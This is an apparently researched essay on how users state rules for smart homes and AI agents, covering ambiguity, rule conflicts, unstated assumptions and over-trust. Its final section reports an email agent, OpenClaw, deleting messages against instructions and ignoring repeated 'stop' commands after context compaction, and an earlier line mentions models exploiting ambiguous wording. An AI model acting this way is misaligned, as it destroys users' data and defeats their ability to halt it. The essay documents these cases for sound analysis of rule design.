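The example rule also has an event reading and a state reading. Under the event reading, the agent must ask before deleting an item that is important at that moment. Under the state reading, no important item may remain deleted without the user's approval. Suppose the agent deletes a parking receipt without asking in May, when no one needs it, and a fine arrives in June that makes the receipt important. The agent has followed the rule under the event reading, but under the state reading it should now restore the receipt if it is still in the trash.

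### Stating a limit instead of writing rules

The statement about the window came from a survey in which Zhang and colleagues asked 71 smart-home users for ten statements each, preferably five about what should always be true and five about what should never be true. Half the participants first saw four sample statements. Nearly all the answers fell into seven kinds:

| Kind of limit | Example | Share, no samples shown | Share, samples shown |
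|---|---|---|---|
| One state, unconditional | The refrigerator is always on | 40.6% | 14.7% |
| One event, unconditional | The thermostat never goes above 75 degrees | 24.1% | 14.5% |
| One state, with a duration | The lights stay on for at least 30 seconds | 0.9% | 7.5% |
| Several states together | The washing machine and dishwasher never run at once | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A state, given another state | The stove is always off if nobody is home | 1.6% | 7.5% |
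| An event, given a state | The window never opens while the air conditioning is on | 26.3% | 40.7% |
| An event, given another event | The door always locks after I come in | 5.3% | 13.8% |

Without samples, people mostly wrote limits with no conditions. Samples shifted them towards conditional limits, which suggests that people have conditions in mind that they don't think to write down. The example rule forbids an event (deletion) while a state holds (the item is important and unapproved). Even the researchers found the kinds hard to tell apart. Two of them sorted the answers independently and reached a κ of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

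In a second study, Zhang and colleagues tested whether people do better by stating a limit or by writing the trigger-action rules themselves. They assigned each of 78 participants to one method and gave each person seven of 14 tasks. On all 14 tasks, more of the people who stated limits got the answer right, and the difference was statistically significant on five.

Stating the limit helped most when the task needed several rules. In one task, a robot vacuum cleaner kept getting caught on a curtain's drawstring, which lay on the floor whenever the curtains were open. Participants who wrote rules needed one for the robot starting while the curtains were open and another for the curtains opening while the robot was running. Fewer than 5% wrote both. Participants who stated the limit only had to say that the robot must never be on while the curtains are open, and over 55% got it right.

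When a task needed only one rule, such as preventing a room from getting too hot, the two groups often did about equally well. Some tasks were hard with either method. Every participant missed some cases in a task that required two limits or six rules. When the task was to delay vacuuming while guests were in the house, most people forgot to say that the vacuuming should start after they left. A limit only specifies what must not happen, so people can easily overlook what must still get done.

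Stating limits also produced a mistake of its own. In the vacuum task, some participants chose the template "should always occur together" for the open curtain and the running robot, which made the robot start every time the curtain opened. Participants rated the rule interface slightly more usable, at 70.4 points out of 100 against 63.2, though the difference just missed statistical significance. The researchers based the tasks on limits that people wanted in the first survey, which probably favoured limits.

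McCall and colleagues examined such templates in a survey of 174 smart-home users. Most could choose a suitable template. 91% did so for lights that should blink only when there is smoke, and 71% for lights that should never blink for more than half an hour. Filling in the blanks was harder, and success depended heavily on the template's wording. For windows that should be closed when it rains, 98% succeeded with "I [always/never] want __" but only 37% with "__ and __ should [always/never] occur together". Everyone who chose "always" in the second template got it wrong, while 89% of those who chose "never" got it right.

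According to McCall and colleagues, people seem to read "A and B should always occur together" as "if A, then B", but it formally means "A if and only if B". A policy stating that "it is raining" and "the windows are closed" should always occur together therefore also requires the windows to be open whenever it is dry. The mismatch is the same as with the Boolean "and".

People sometimes did worse with "never" than with "always". For a bedroom that should stay below 73 degrees at night, 76% filled in "__ should always be active" correctly, but only 27% filled in the "never" version correctly. Nobody filled in "Whenever __ make sure that __" correctly for this goal, even though people often picked that template as the most natural in another task. Experience with computing or home automation made little consistent difference, so experienced users make these mistakes too.

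These results are a reason to tell an agent what must always be true ("Nobody outside the family may have access to my medical files") instead of listing the steps that would keep it true. But AutoTap's users benefited because software worked out every rule their limit required and guaranteed that the rules met it. An agent given the same sentence must work out the cases itself, with no guarantee that it will find both the robot and the curtain.

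### Faults that appear when rules run

Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues (2019) studied whether people notice faults in finished rules. In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming*, they identified ten classes of bug involving control flow, timing and mistaken expectations. They showed 153 participants a series of rules, half of which contained a bug, and asked them to predict what would happen. For most classes, the bug made it harder for participants to predict the outcome correctly.

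One of the bugs is repeated triggering. The rule "If I come within a mile of a pizza shop, order me a pizza" can order many pizzas, because the system keeps checking its rules while the user is still near the shop. Another is the infinite loop, in which two rules keep triggering each other. Zancanaro and colleagues included one scenario of each kind. When the rules used "if", only 2 of the 15 students who had read a simple description of the system predicted the outcome correctly, compared with 7 of the 15 who had read that it checks its rules in a repeating cycle. Across all six scenarios, however, the effect of explaining the cycle was not statistically significant.

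McCall and colleagues gave 273 other participants a definition and an example of a problem pattern, then asked which of four small programs contained it. Guessing would give 25%. Several of the patterns came from Brackenbury's work. The results for those, over two rounds with different programs, were:

| Pattern | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | 81% | 47% |
| Rules with opposite effects that may run at the same time | 51% | 48% |
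| A rule without its natural partner, such as "on" without "off" | 30% | 46% |
| Rules that ignore how long an action takes | 52% | 15% |

People recognised redundant rules more easily, with 83% spotting two rules with different triggers but the same result. Only 37% identified a chain, in which one rule sets off another, although 58% had called the pattern easy or very easy to understand. McCall and colleagues give an example in which each rule looks harmless on its own. One unlocks the door when the owner comes near, and another switches off the security camera when the door is unlocked, so the camera stops recording whenever the owner approaches.

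An email agent can chain rules just as easily. Someone might write "Move client emails to Done once I've answered them" in January and "Empty the Done folder every Friday" in April. Together, these rules make the agent delete every client email the user has answered, including important ones. A user who thinks about one rule at a time would have no reason to expect this.

People also have trouble spotting a missing rule, and only some kinds of extra information help. When McCall and colleagues told participants that a program meant to control a window was missing a rule, 19% supplied it. When participants also learned the state of the home in which the program would fail, 50% did. A full trace of the events leading up to the failure was no better than being told only that a rule was missing, with 20% supplying it.

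### Who wins when rules conflict

Pamela Zave and Lana Yarosh studied what people expect when rules conflict, using a smart lock on a front door. Zave, Cheung and Yarosh (2015), in *Toward User-Centric Feature Composition for the Internet of Things*, describe its four features, from highest priority to lowest:

1. Electronic operation locks or unlocks the door when someone uses the keypad, and holds that setting for one minute.
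2. Intruder defence keeps the door locked while sensors behind the house detect a possible intruder.
3. Hands-free entry unlocks the door for three minutes when a resident's car arrives.
4. Night lock keeps the door locked during the night.

If two active features conflict, the one with higher priority controls the lock. If no feature is active, the lock stays as it is.

Yarosh and Zave (2017), in *Locked or Not?*, asked people to predict the state of such a lock. One question asked whether the door is locked when a resident has driven home with a car full of shopping and is still carrying bags into the house five minutes later. Yarosh reports in *87% of People Got This Question about Their Door Lock Wrong!* that 87% answered incorrectly. In the daytime, the door is unlocked, because hands-free entry unlocked it when the car arrived and stopped controlling it after three minutes, and nothing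 has locked it since. The participant with the best score was a lawyer, and nobody answered all 15 questions correctly.

Most questions about the lock can be easier than this. In a pilot that Zave and colleagues describe, 20 employees of a large company answered questions about 20 scenarios, and 88% of their answers were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They easily understood that an unlocked setting lasts for a minute, but had difficulty with what happens next, when the lock might return to its previous state, go to some default or stay as it is.

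Yarosh's explanation is that people expect an automated lock to err on the side of locking, even where an ordinary lock would have stayed open. They assume the system defaults to the safer option, both when two rules conflict and when no rule applies. This is a belief about how the designers set priorities, and users cannot check it by reading the individual rules.

The designers had good reasons to set some priorities differently. They ranked the keypad above intruder defence partly because the sensors would give false alarms, but also because a resident might be running from a real intruder and need someone inside to let them in. A locked door is usually safer, but not always. In the shopping case, though, the users' expectation is reasonable. Zave and colleagues note that a household could meet it by adding a lowest-priority feature that always sets the door to locked.

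A rule that is overridden can also take effect later, when nobody expects it. Zave and colleagues imagine a resident who drives home just as a squirrel sets off the intruder sensors. Hands-free entry would normally unlock the front door, but intruder defence keeps it locked, so the resident walks round to the back, sees the squirrel and goes in that way. The alarm clears before hands-free entry times out, and the front door unlocks while the resident believes it is locked. They propose that a feature carrying out a person's request should cancel that request when a higher-priority feature overrides it.

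McCall and colleagues found a pattern that may reflect the same belief. When they asked people what they used, or would use, home automations for, 69% of the answers mentioned comfort and convenience and 54% security, but fewer than 6% mentioned safety. The researchers suggest that people want safety "as an implicit property" of the home, something they shouldn't have to program. This is weaker evidence than the lock study, because people can only automate the devices they have, and far more participants had smart televisions than smart thermostats.

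People may expect the same of AI agents, though this is still a guess, and the example rule could often conflict with later instructions. A user might set the rule in March and type "Clear out my inbox by noon" in June. If the user believes that safety rules take priority by default, they would see no need to mention the March rule. The agent might instead follow the newer instruction, just as the smart lock applies the more recent of two settings with equal priority. In the Windows XP file permissions that Maxion and Reeder studied, by contrast, an explicit "deny" overrode a group's permission. Conventions differ between products, and users can't tell from the wording of a prohibition which one applies.

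A user can state the priority in the rule itself, for example, "This rule still applies when I ask you to tidy up or clear things out, unless I say that I'm suspending it." The drawback is that a later "Invoices are fine" no longer counts as an exception unless the user remembers to suspend the rule for invoices. Users who expect the agent to err towards caution when it can't tell whether something is important also need to say so separately, with a sentence such as "If you're not sure, ask."

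## What users leave unsaid

Someone who tells a house-sitter "Don't let anyone in while I'm away" doesn't add "except the fire brigade", because the exception is too obvious to mention. Users leave similar things out of the rules they give to machines. A rule is underspecified when it doesn't cover a case for which its author would want a definite answer. This differs from the problem with "and" and "not", which are present in the rule but can be read in more than one way. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a language model can behave in several valid but inconsistent ways when a prompt omits essential requirements.

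### Grice's account of conversation

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) notes that linguists regard underspecification as a common feature of human language. The philosopher Paul Grice explained in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) why it usually does no harm. He argued that conversation depends on each party contributing what its shared purpose requires, which he called the cooperative principle. Speakers should give as much information as needed and no more (Quantity), say only what they have reason to believe (Quality), be relevant (Relation) and be clear (Manner).

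In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by mentions a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open, but the driver assumes the remark is relevant. It would be irrelevant if the garage were shut, so the driver concludes that the garage is probably open. Grice called this kind of unstated conclusion an implicature.

Saying more than necessary can mislead. A house-sitter who hears "Don't let anyone in except the fire brigade" might refuse to let in an ambulance crew, because a speaker who lists one exception seems to have listed them all.

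A user who tells an AI system "Never delete or send anything important without asking me" leaves out the rule's purpose, which may be to avoid irreversible losses and embarrassments, as well as much of its scope and all of its exceptions. For example, if the user has just dictated "Tell Anna I accept the job", most people would take the request itself as permission to send an important message.

Applied to machines, Grice's account gives an argument with three premises:

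1. Users treat the system as a cooperative listener.
2. They therefore omit a rule's purpose, scope and obvious exceptions.
3. The system lacks some of the knowledge that a human listener would use to supply them, so it has to guess.

If all three are true, a rule can fail even though its author worded it as sensibly as anyone would for a human assistant.

### Whether people expect machines to cooperate

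People readily credit a machine with background knowledge. In *Human Mental Models of Humanoid Robots*, Lee, Lau and colleagues (2005) showed Hong Kong students a video of a robot talking to an experimenter. Half the students heard it speak Cantonese and learned that it came from a Hong Kong institute. The others heard it speak English and learned that it came from New York. The students then estimated how likely the robot was to recognise various landmarks. In the first experiment, with 60 students, they gave the Hong Kong robot an 83% chance of recognising landmarks familiar only to people in Hong Kong, and the New York robot 64%. In a second experiment, with 48 students, the estimates were 88% and 77%.

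The effect was lopsided, as the robot's origin made almost no difference for landmarks familiar only to New Yorkers (58% for the New York robot and 57% for the other). Students also rated both robots as very likely to know landmarks famous everywhere. They seem to have started from what people know and adjusted for the robot's background, although a robot's accent is poor evidence of what is in its database.

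Lee and colleagues did not measure what the students would then have told the robot. They rely instead on studies of human conversation, in which speakers describe a landmark more briefly if they expect the listener to know it. Users of an email agent may also say less about things they expect it to know. Someone who sees the agent refer correctly to "your accountant" could easily assume that it also knows which of the accountant's messages matter.

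The way people use rewards and punishments is stronger evidence that they expect a listener to look for their intentions. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path into a house while staying out of the garden. Each dog took a single step, and the trainer responded on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats.

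A learner that only maximises reward will exploit any loop of steps that pays off. If the steps round the loop earn f₀, f₁, …, fₙ, and the learner multiplies each later reward by a further factor γ between 0 and 1, the loop pays off when

f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + … + γⁿfₙ > 0

Suppose a trainer gives praise worth 0.5 for each step towards the house and nothing for a step back. The dog can then collect praise by walking back and forth and never go in. Of the 39 trainers, 36 created at least one loop that gave the dog a net reward. They apparently expected the dog to infer "that was the right way to go", but a reward-maximising learner would infer "that is how to get praise". Similar proportions of other participants created such loops when their scale had only physical rewards and punishments (36 of 40) or only spoken ones (35 of 40).

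Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect harmless punishments to work as well as harmful ones, as long as they communicate something. This expectation suits human learners. Research cited in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) found that people can teach one another simple concepts by example almost optimally.

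A current agent can interpret "Thanks for checking" as a message rather than learning from the praise as a reward-maximising dog would, so it is unlikely to fail in the same way. But the user may believe they have taught the agent to ask about every contract, when they have only thanked it for asking about one.

### Early adopters who spelled everything out

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, sixteen professionals each had 20 minutes to describe a long project to a human colleague and 20 minutes to describe it to an AI. The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words, against 175 for the colleague. Participants saw the AI as a "literal executor" that would follow the letter of an instruction and miss its spirit. One software engineer worried that an AI told to use a database would choose a sophisticated one that was very hard to maintain, whereas a colleague would see that the project needed something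 simpler. Others expected the AI to "steamroll" ahead and specified points where it had to stop and report.

This is evidence against the premise that users treat systems as cooperative listeners. But it supports the link between how people picture a listener and what they leave out, because people who expected a literal reader wrote more down. Galotti and Ganong's 1985 experiment with non-programmers provides similar evidence.

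Lay users may not behave like these professionals, who all worked at one technology company, used AI tools extensively and often wrote specifications for work. The paper suggests that non-technical users with the same doubts might give informal instructions or avoid delegating altogether. Other evidence is mixed. Some of the non-programmers who wrote comment filters for Wang and colleagues resorted to prompts that resembled keyword lists, as if writing for a literal reader. But the people who misjudged Yarosh and Zave's door lock expected it to err towards safety although no rule required this. Lay users probably differ from one another, and the same person may write differently for a chatty assistant than for a settings page.

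Even a long brief needs a cooperative reader. One designer's brief told the AI "Never make assumptions", which no reader can follow literally, because understanding a sentence requires assumptions. The same brief told the AI to get in touch whenever it was uncertain, which only helps if the AI can detect its own uncertainty. A long list can also lead a cooperative reader to conclude that anything missing from it is allowed. Participants never ran their briefs, so the study can't show whether the longer ones worked better.

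### Omissions that users don't know about

Grice's account best explains omissions by speakers who could fill the gap if asked. Many gaps occur simply because the user never thought of the case or was wrong about the facts.

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, examined 100 conversations between real users and coding agents. Annotators with software expertise compared what each user had asked for with what the task required. In 47 conversations, carrying out the instruction literally would not have been enough, because it was incomplete (24), incorrect (14) or both (9). The annotators attributed 25 of these gaps to the user's limited view of the project, 17 to the user's preferences, experience or expertise, and 5 to causes unrelated to the user's mental state.

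In the paper's example, a user sees an error about a missing module, concludes that a software package isn't installed, and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different environment. An agent that filled in the user's unstated assumptions would still reinstall the package, because the user wrongly assumed it was missing.

The 47% is probably too high for everyday use. Ruan and colleagues included only conversations of more than eight turns, and some conversations run long because the first instruction was poor. They also studied programming tasks, where users are unlikely to be typical lay users and most instructions are goals. Still, the same kind of gap can occur in a safety rule. Someone who believes that documents disappear only through deletion won't mention overwriting, and won't be deliberately leaving it to the agent's common sense.

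The second premise therefore covers only some omissions. Learning that the agent reads rules literally can help users write down exceptions they had taken for granted, but it does little to help with cases they have never thought of.

### How well models fill the gaps

Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products), stated some of them in each prompt and tested whether three models also met the rest. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. Models did best on format requirements (70.7%) and much worse on conditional ones (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather when the weather matters. The example rule is also conditional, since it applies only if an item is important, so an agent's general good behavior is a poor guide to how well it will infer what the user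 left unsaid in a rule like this.

A model's guesses about what users want also change when the model is updated. After updates, compliance with unstated requirements was almost twice as likely as compliance with stated ones to drop by more than 20%. One GPT-4o update in 2024 made the model 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when not asked to. Yang and colleagues consider underspecification a smaller problem for ordinary users than for developers, because a user's prompt usually has to work only once. But a standing rule has to work for months on messages its author hasn't seen, so a lay user who writes one faces the same problem as a developer and doesn't have a developer's tests.

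Stating every requirement does not fully solve the problem either. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time on average when it was the only one listed, but GPT-4o met only 85.0% when a prompt listed 19, or almost three failures per answer. Newer models probably handle long lists better, so the more lasting problem may be that people state the wrong things. Without being told, models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' real prompts, so many of those instructions may have been unnecessary.

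The agents in the coding conversations handled gaps poorly. In 22 of the 47 cases with a gap, the agent carried out the instruction as given. In 16 it asked about an ambiguity but accepted the user's mistaken framing, and in 9 it found the gap and acted on it. Part of the difficulty is that models don't use what they can infer. Ruan and colleagues built a separate test from invented scenarios in which the user holds a mistaken belief. GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions scored an average of 26 out of 100 when the prompt told it to reason step by step, and 37 when the prompt told it to work out the user's beliefs and background. Even the higher score leaves plenty of room for wrong guesses, though scenarios built around mistaken beliefs are harder than most requests.

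### Vague limits for robots

In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) studied a robot arm that hands someone a mug of coffee near a table and a laptop. If the robot guesses the user's preferences wrongly, it can scald the person or ruin the laptop. The researchers described these preferences with five features: the mug's distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. Each feature can be wanted, unwanted or irrelevant, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding the case where all five are irrelevant.

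"Stay away" could mean many things to a robot arm, because the user hasn't specified what to avoid. A single demonstration is ambiguous too, since a path that curves round a laptop may also happen to stay close to the person. But if the user both says "Stay away" and guides the arm round the laptop, a language model can compare that path with the shortest one and infer what the user wanted to avoid.

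A user who names an object still hasn't said how far the rule extends. Someone who says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" presumably wants the phone to stay dry too. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses a language model to broaden "laptop" to electronics in general. In a simulated task that required only this kind of broadening, its system scored 0.91 on a scale from the worst possible path (0) to the best (1), while a method that could only add new features scored 0.59. Users could easily miss a failure to broaden the rule, because a robot that avoids only the laptop will usually also avoid a phone lying next to it, until somebody moves the laptop.

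The system relies on common sense, so it handles widely shared preferences well but fails on personal or unusual ones. Its 12-participant study could not test those, because the researchers had set the preferences in advance.

It can also be unclear what counts as breaking a rule. Under the written instructions in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) for judging whether a robot has avoided a wine bottle, the robot fails if it tips the bottle or pushes another object into it. Few users would think to mention either condition.

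Other rules forbid too much. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) favours "never touch a person while holding a knife" over "never touch a person". The broader rule would prevent a care robot from helping anyone out of a chair.

Whether an action is dangerous often depends on what the objects are for. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) calls this semantic safety and notes that a robot can't easily infer such dangers from positions and shapes alone. The harm may also come much later, as with a towel on a cold heater, which does no damage until someone turns the heater on. Non-technical users can express such limits naturally in words, as *From Words to Safety* (2025) observes, but it is still hard to connect vague instructions to what a robot perceives.

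The robot in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) needs no rule from the user, because it infers limits from what it sees. This might protect the towel. It would not protect an ugly vase that matters to its owner because it was their mother's, since nothing in the room reveals that. "Be careful" wouldn't protect the vase either, because it names neither an object nor a way of moving. (For remarks as vague as "This doesn't feel good", *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) has the robot ask an open question.)

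### The letter of a rule and its purpose

A user who can't foresee every case could state the rule's purpose. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) compares instructions, which name an action, with descriptions, which explain what is valuable. In its simulations, instructions worked best when the speaker knew the listener's situation, and descriptions worked best when the listener might face many situations. A user writing a standing rule is in the second position, because they can't know which messages will arrive. The simulations involved no human speakers and gave the listener only three possible actions, so they don't show that lay users can describe their purposes well.

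The user might add, "I don't want to lose anything I can't get back, or have people receive things I haven't checked." This gives the agent a reason to ask before overwriting the only copy of a document, which the original wording might not cover. But the agent could also reason that, because a backup exists, it needn't ask before deleting an important file. This is a risk because models exploited ambiguous wording in experiments by Choi and colleagues. A user can prevent it by adding, "Use this reason to decide when else to ask, never to skip a question."

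### Two ways to misread "important"

"Important" is vague. It has clear cases at both ends and no sharp line between them, and where the line falls depends on the user's life more than on the message. An agent can draw it in the wrong place in either direction:

| Item the agent is about to delete | Does the user want a question? | Narrow reading: contracts, bills and urgent mail | Broad reading: anything someone might want again |
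|---|---|---|---|
| A signed lease | Yes | Asks | Asks |
| A friend's email with a new address | Yes | Deletes | Asks |
| A photo from the user's grandmother | Yes | Deletes | Asks |
| A shop's expired discount code | No | Deletes | Asks |

The narrow reading fails to protect two items the user cares about. Under the broad reading, the agent protects everything but asks about every piece of mail, so it saves the user hardly any work.

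Better judgement would reduce both kinds of error, but the trade-off remains as long as the agent is uncertain. Let p be the probability that an item is important to the user, L the loss if the agent wrongly deletes it, and c the inconvenience of one question. Asking is worthwhile when pL > c, or p > c/L. If a wrong deletion is 200 times as bad as an interruption, the agent should ask whenever p is above 0.5%.

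Suppose an AI system has 1,000 old newsletters to delete, each with a 0.2% chance of containing something important. It deletes them all without asking and loses two important items on average. To save those two items, it would have to ask 1,000 questions, or ask once about the whole batch and rely on the user to spot them.

The user's rule gives neither L nor c, and L differs between deleting and sending. A deleted message may sit in the trash for weeks, while a sent one usually can't be recalled. Most users would therefore want the agent to ask more readily before sending, but the word "important" seems to set the same standard for both.

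Users can get round this by splitting the rule and replacing "important" with something easier to recognise: "Ask me before you send anything. Ask me before you delete anything that a person wrote to me." This covers the friend's address and the grandmother's photo, but the AI would also have to ask before deleting each one-line "Thanks!" in the mailbox. It doesn't cover the lease if the letting agency's software sent it automatically.

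## Trusting that a rule is understood, remembered and enforced

Someone who types "Never delete or send anything important without asking me" and then goes to lunch is relying on the agent to follow the rule. Over-trust means relying on a system more than its reliability warrants. Whether this person over-trusts the agent depends on how likely it is to break the rule and how much harm that would do.

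The user's choice between watching the agent and leaving it alone resembles the agent's choice between asking and deleting. If the user would catch a breach in time, watching is worthwhile when rL > c, where r is the actual chance of a breach, L is the harm it would do and c is the burden of an afternoon spent watching. The user doesn't know r and has to rely on an estimate, r̂. They over-trust the agent when r̂L < c but rL > c, because they leave it alone when they should watch it. With c = 1 and L = 200, the threshold is again 0.5%, so a user who estimates the chance at 0.1% when it is really 2% over-trusts the agent. If the agent only handles newsletters and L is 5, the same wrong estimate does no harm, because watching wouldn't be worthwhile even at 2%.

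A user can underestimate the risk that a rule will fail by believing that the agent understands the rule, will keep it, or cannot break it. Whether the agent understands the rule depends on language, whether it keeps the rule depends on memory, and whether it can break the rule depends on the software around the model. A user can be right about one of these and wrong about another. The risks also compound. If the agent has a 95% chance of understanding the rule, a 95% chance of still having it when it matters, and a 95% chance of then obeying it, the chance that the rule protects the user is 0.95³, or about 86%. A user who has only thought about whether the wording is clear would probably guess 95%.

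### Believing that the agent has understood

People overestimate how well others understand them, even when they know that their words are ambiguous. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, Keysar and Henly (2002) asked speakers to say ambiguous sentences while trying to convey one meaning. The study used 40 pairs of speakers and listeners, mostly students, and 16 sentences. One was "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", with a picture of a man running after a woman who was cycling. After each sentence, the speaker turned away so as not to see the listener's face and judged whether the listener had understood.

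Speakers thought they had got their meaning across 72% of the time, and in fact they had done so 61% of the time, according to *Illusion of Transparency*, an essay on this line of research. When listeners misunderstood, speakers believed in 46% of cases that they had understood. When listeners understood, speakers doubted it in only 12%. Out of 100 sentences, that gives roughly the following:

| | Speaker believed the listener understood | Speaker doubted it |
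|---|---|---|
| Listener understood | 54 | 7 |
| Listener misunderstood | 18 | 21 |

When speakers believed that a listener had understood, they were wrong about a quarter of the time (18 of 72). The student newspaper Chicago Maroon gave this share as 46%, but that figure is incompatible with the others. When speakers doubted that they had been understood, they were usually right, but they didn't doubt it often enough.

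Knowing the intended meaning does not fully explain the error. In a second experiment, 37 people who also knew the meaning listened to recordings of the speakers and estimated that the original listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true figure. Keysar attributed the difference to the act of speaking, which takes effort and makes speakers very aware of their own stresses and pauses. If this carries over to writing, a user's partner who knows what the user wants from an agent may judge the rule's wording better than the user does.

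Speakers' tendency to overestimate how clearly they communicate may not carry over completely to typed rules, which have no stresses or pauses. Schonwlad reports in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* that speakers overestimated themselves more when a sentence's grammar was ambiguous than when a single word was. Henly attributed this to speakers realising that intonation could not show whether "letter" meant a character or something in the post. Someone typing to an agent might realise that intonation cannot clarify any part of the sentence. However, the experiment supplied the sentences and warned speakers that every one was ambiguous. People who write their own rules get no such warning, and Keysar and Henly expected them to do worse.

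Feedback from the listener may not help much. The listeners in the experiment were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. *Illusions of understanding* describes a later experiment in which Chinese speakers recorded phrases with four possible meanings. Chinese listeners picked the intended meaning 44% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The speakers estimated that listeners had succeeded 70% of the time, and the listeners estimated 85%.

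Professionals also overestimate how well others understand what matters most. The University of Chicago's *All research* page describes hospital interns handing over their patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the incoming intern did not recognise what the departing intern considered the most important information, yet the interns rated the quality of the handover as high. They had the same training and were discussing one patient at a time. A user who writes "important" to an agent asks it to make a similar judgement about thousands of messages, with much less shared background.

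#### Expecting a chatbot to see what only the user can see

Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, tested whether people make this kind of mistake about a machine. They showed 327 students in German-speaking countries recordings of conversations with ChatGPT's voice function. In one conversation, Hannah asks how long the cafeteria will stay open, and the chatbot answers that it will be open for another half an hour. Depending on the version, she then finds the cafeteria open or its doors locked, but the chatbot has no way to detect which. In both versions she replies in the same neutral voice, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria."

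The students predicted that the chatbot would take the remark as sarcastic in 1.4% of answers when it was sincere and 35.8% when it was sarcastic. They let their own knowledge of the locked doors affect their judgement of what the chatbot would understand. Experience with chatbots made no measurable difference, although about two-thirds of the students described theirs as extensive or very extensive.

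The result is weaker than it first appears. The students heard sarcasm in 82% of the sarcastic versions, but when they had to choose between two possible replies from the chatbot, they expected the one that fitted the sarcasm only 17.7% of the time, averaged over all six scenarios. In an older study that *Illusion of Transparency* describes, 59% of people expected a human friend to catch the sarcasm in a similar message. The comparison is loose, because the scenarios differed and Petrasch and Jucks had no human comparison group, but it suggests that people are more cautious about chatbots than about friends. Petrasch and Jucks also studied sarcasm, not rules, but a user who adds "you know which ones I mean" to an instruction is making the same assumption as the students who expected the chatbot to catch the sarcasm.

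People also tend to trust a language model's answers too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), participants read a model's answers to factual questions, along with its explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how certain the model was, participants' confidence came closer to the model's actual accuracy.

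Trusting a factual answer differs from trusting that an agent has understood one's own rule. Users often don't know the answer to a factual question, but when they give a rule they know exactly what they meant, and the only thing they don't know is how the agent interpreted it. The finding about length is the most likely to apply to rules as well. An agent that responds to the example rule with three warm paragraphs about how carefully it will treat the user's mail has given hardly more evidence of understanding than one that replies "OK", but it will probably leave the user feeling safer.

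### Following a robot that has just got lost

In the best-known experiment on over-trust, reported in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot led each participant to a meeting room. It performed badly on the way for half of them, for example by going into the wrong room first. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit, and participants could follow it or leave the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had watched it get lost minutes earlier. In a small follow-up test, the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible way out, and most participants still did not leave by the door they knew.

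In the same research group's earlier simulations on a computer screen, however, people who saw a robot make a mistake tended to stop following it. The smoke, the alarm and the physical robot therefore seem to matter. People in a hurry may take any guidance they get, and a robot with lit-up arms in a smoky corridor looks as though somebody put it there to guide people out. Some participants may also have been trusting the university, assuming it would not let a robot lead them into danger.

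A more basic objection to using this experiment as evidence about safety rules is that the robot gave the instructions and people obeyed them, whereas a user who sets a rule gives the instruction and trusts the machine to interpret it. Someone might follow a satnav down an unfamiliar road without believing it would understand "avoid roads that make my mother nervous". The fire experiment did not require the robot to interpret anything a participant had said.

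The objection is right about whether people assume a machine grasps a rule. Petrasch and Jucks's study is better evidence for that, as is the earlier finding that students assumed a robot from Hong Kong would know Hong Kong landmarks. But the fire experiment does suggest, more narrowly, that seeing a machine fail isn't always enough to make people stop relying on it. A user whose agent misfiled a contract on Monday may still let it handle the mailbox unsupervised on Tuesday, especially if they are busy. That is an extrapolation from 26 people under pressure, and a user at a desk has more time to think than they had.

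### How an agent lost an instruction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let the popular open-source AI agent OpenClaw work on her email. As Willison (2026) quotes her, she asked it to look through the inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had been working well on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting messages without asking.

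A screenshot shows Yue trying to stop the agent from her phone. At 6:00 p.m. she asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop and not do anything, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going and wrote itself a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue ran to the Mac mini and stopped the agent there.

Her explanation was that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Compaction, or context compression, means replacing the older part of a conversation with a summary. It works roughly like this:

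1. A language model doesn't remember earlier steps of a task by itself. At each step, the agent program sends it the conversation so far, including the user's messages, the agent's replies and the results of every command.
2. All of this has to fit into the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. Every batch of emails that the agent reads takes up more of the window.
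3. When the window is nearly full, the program has a model summarise the older part of the conversation. It then puts the summary in place of the original messages.
4. The agent continues from the summary and the most recent messages. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent no longer has it.

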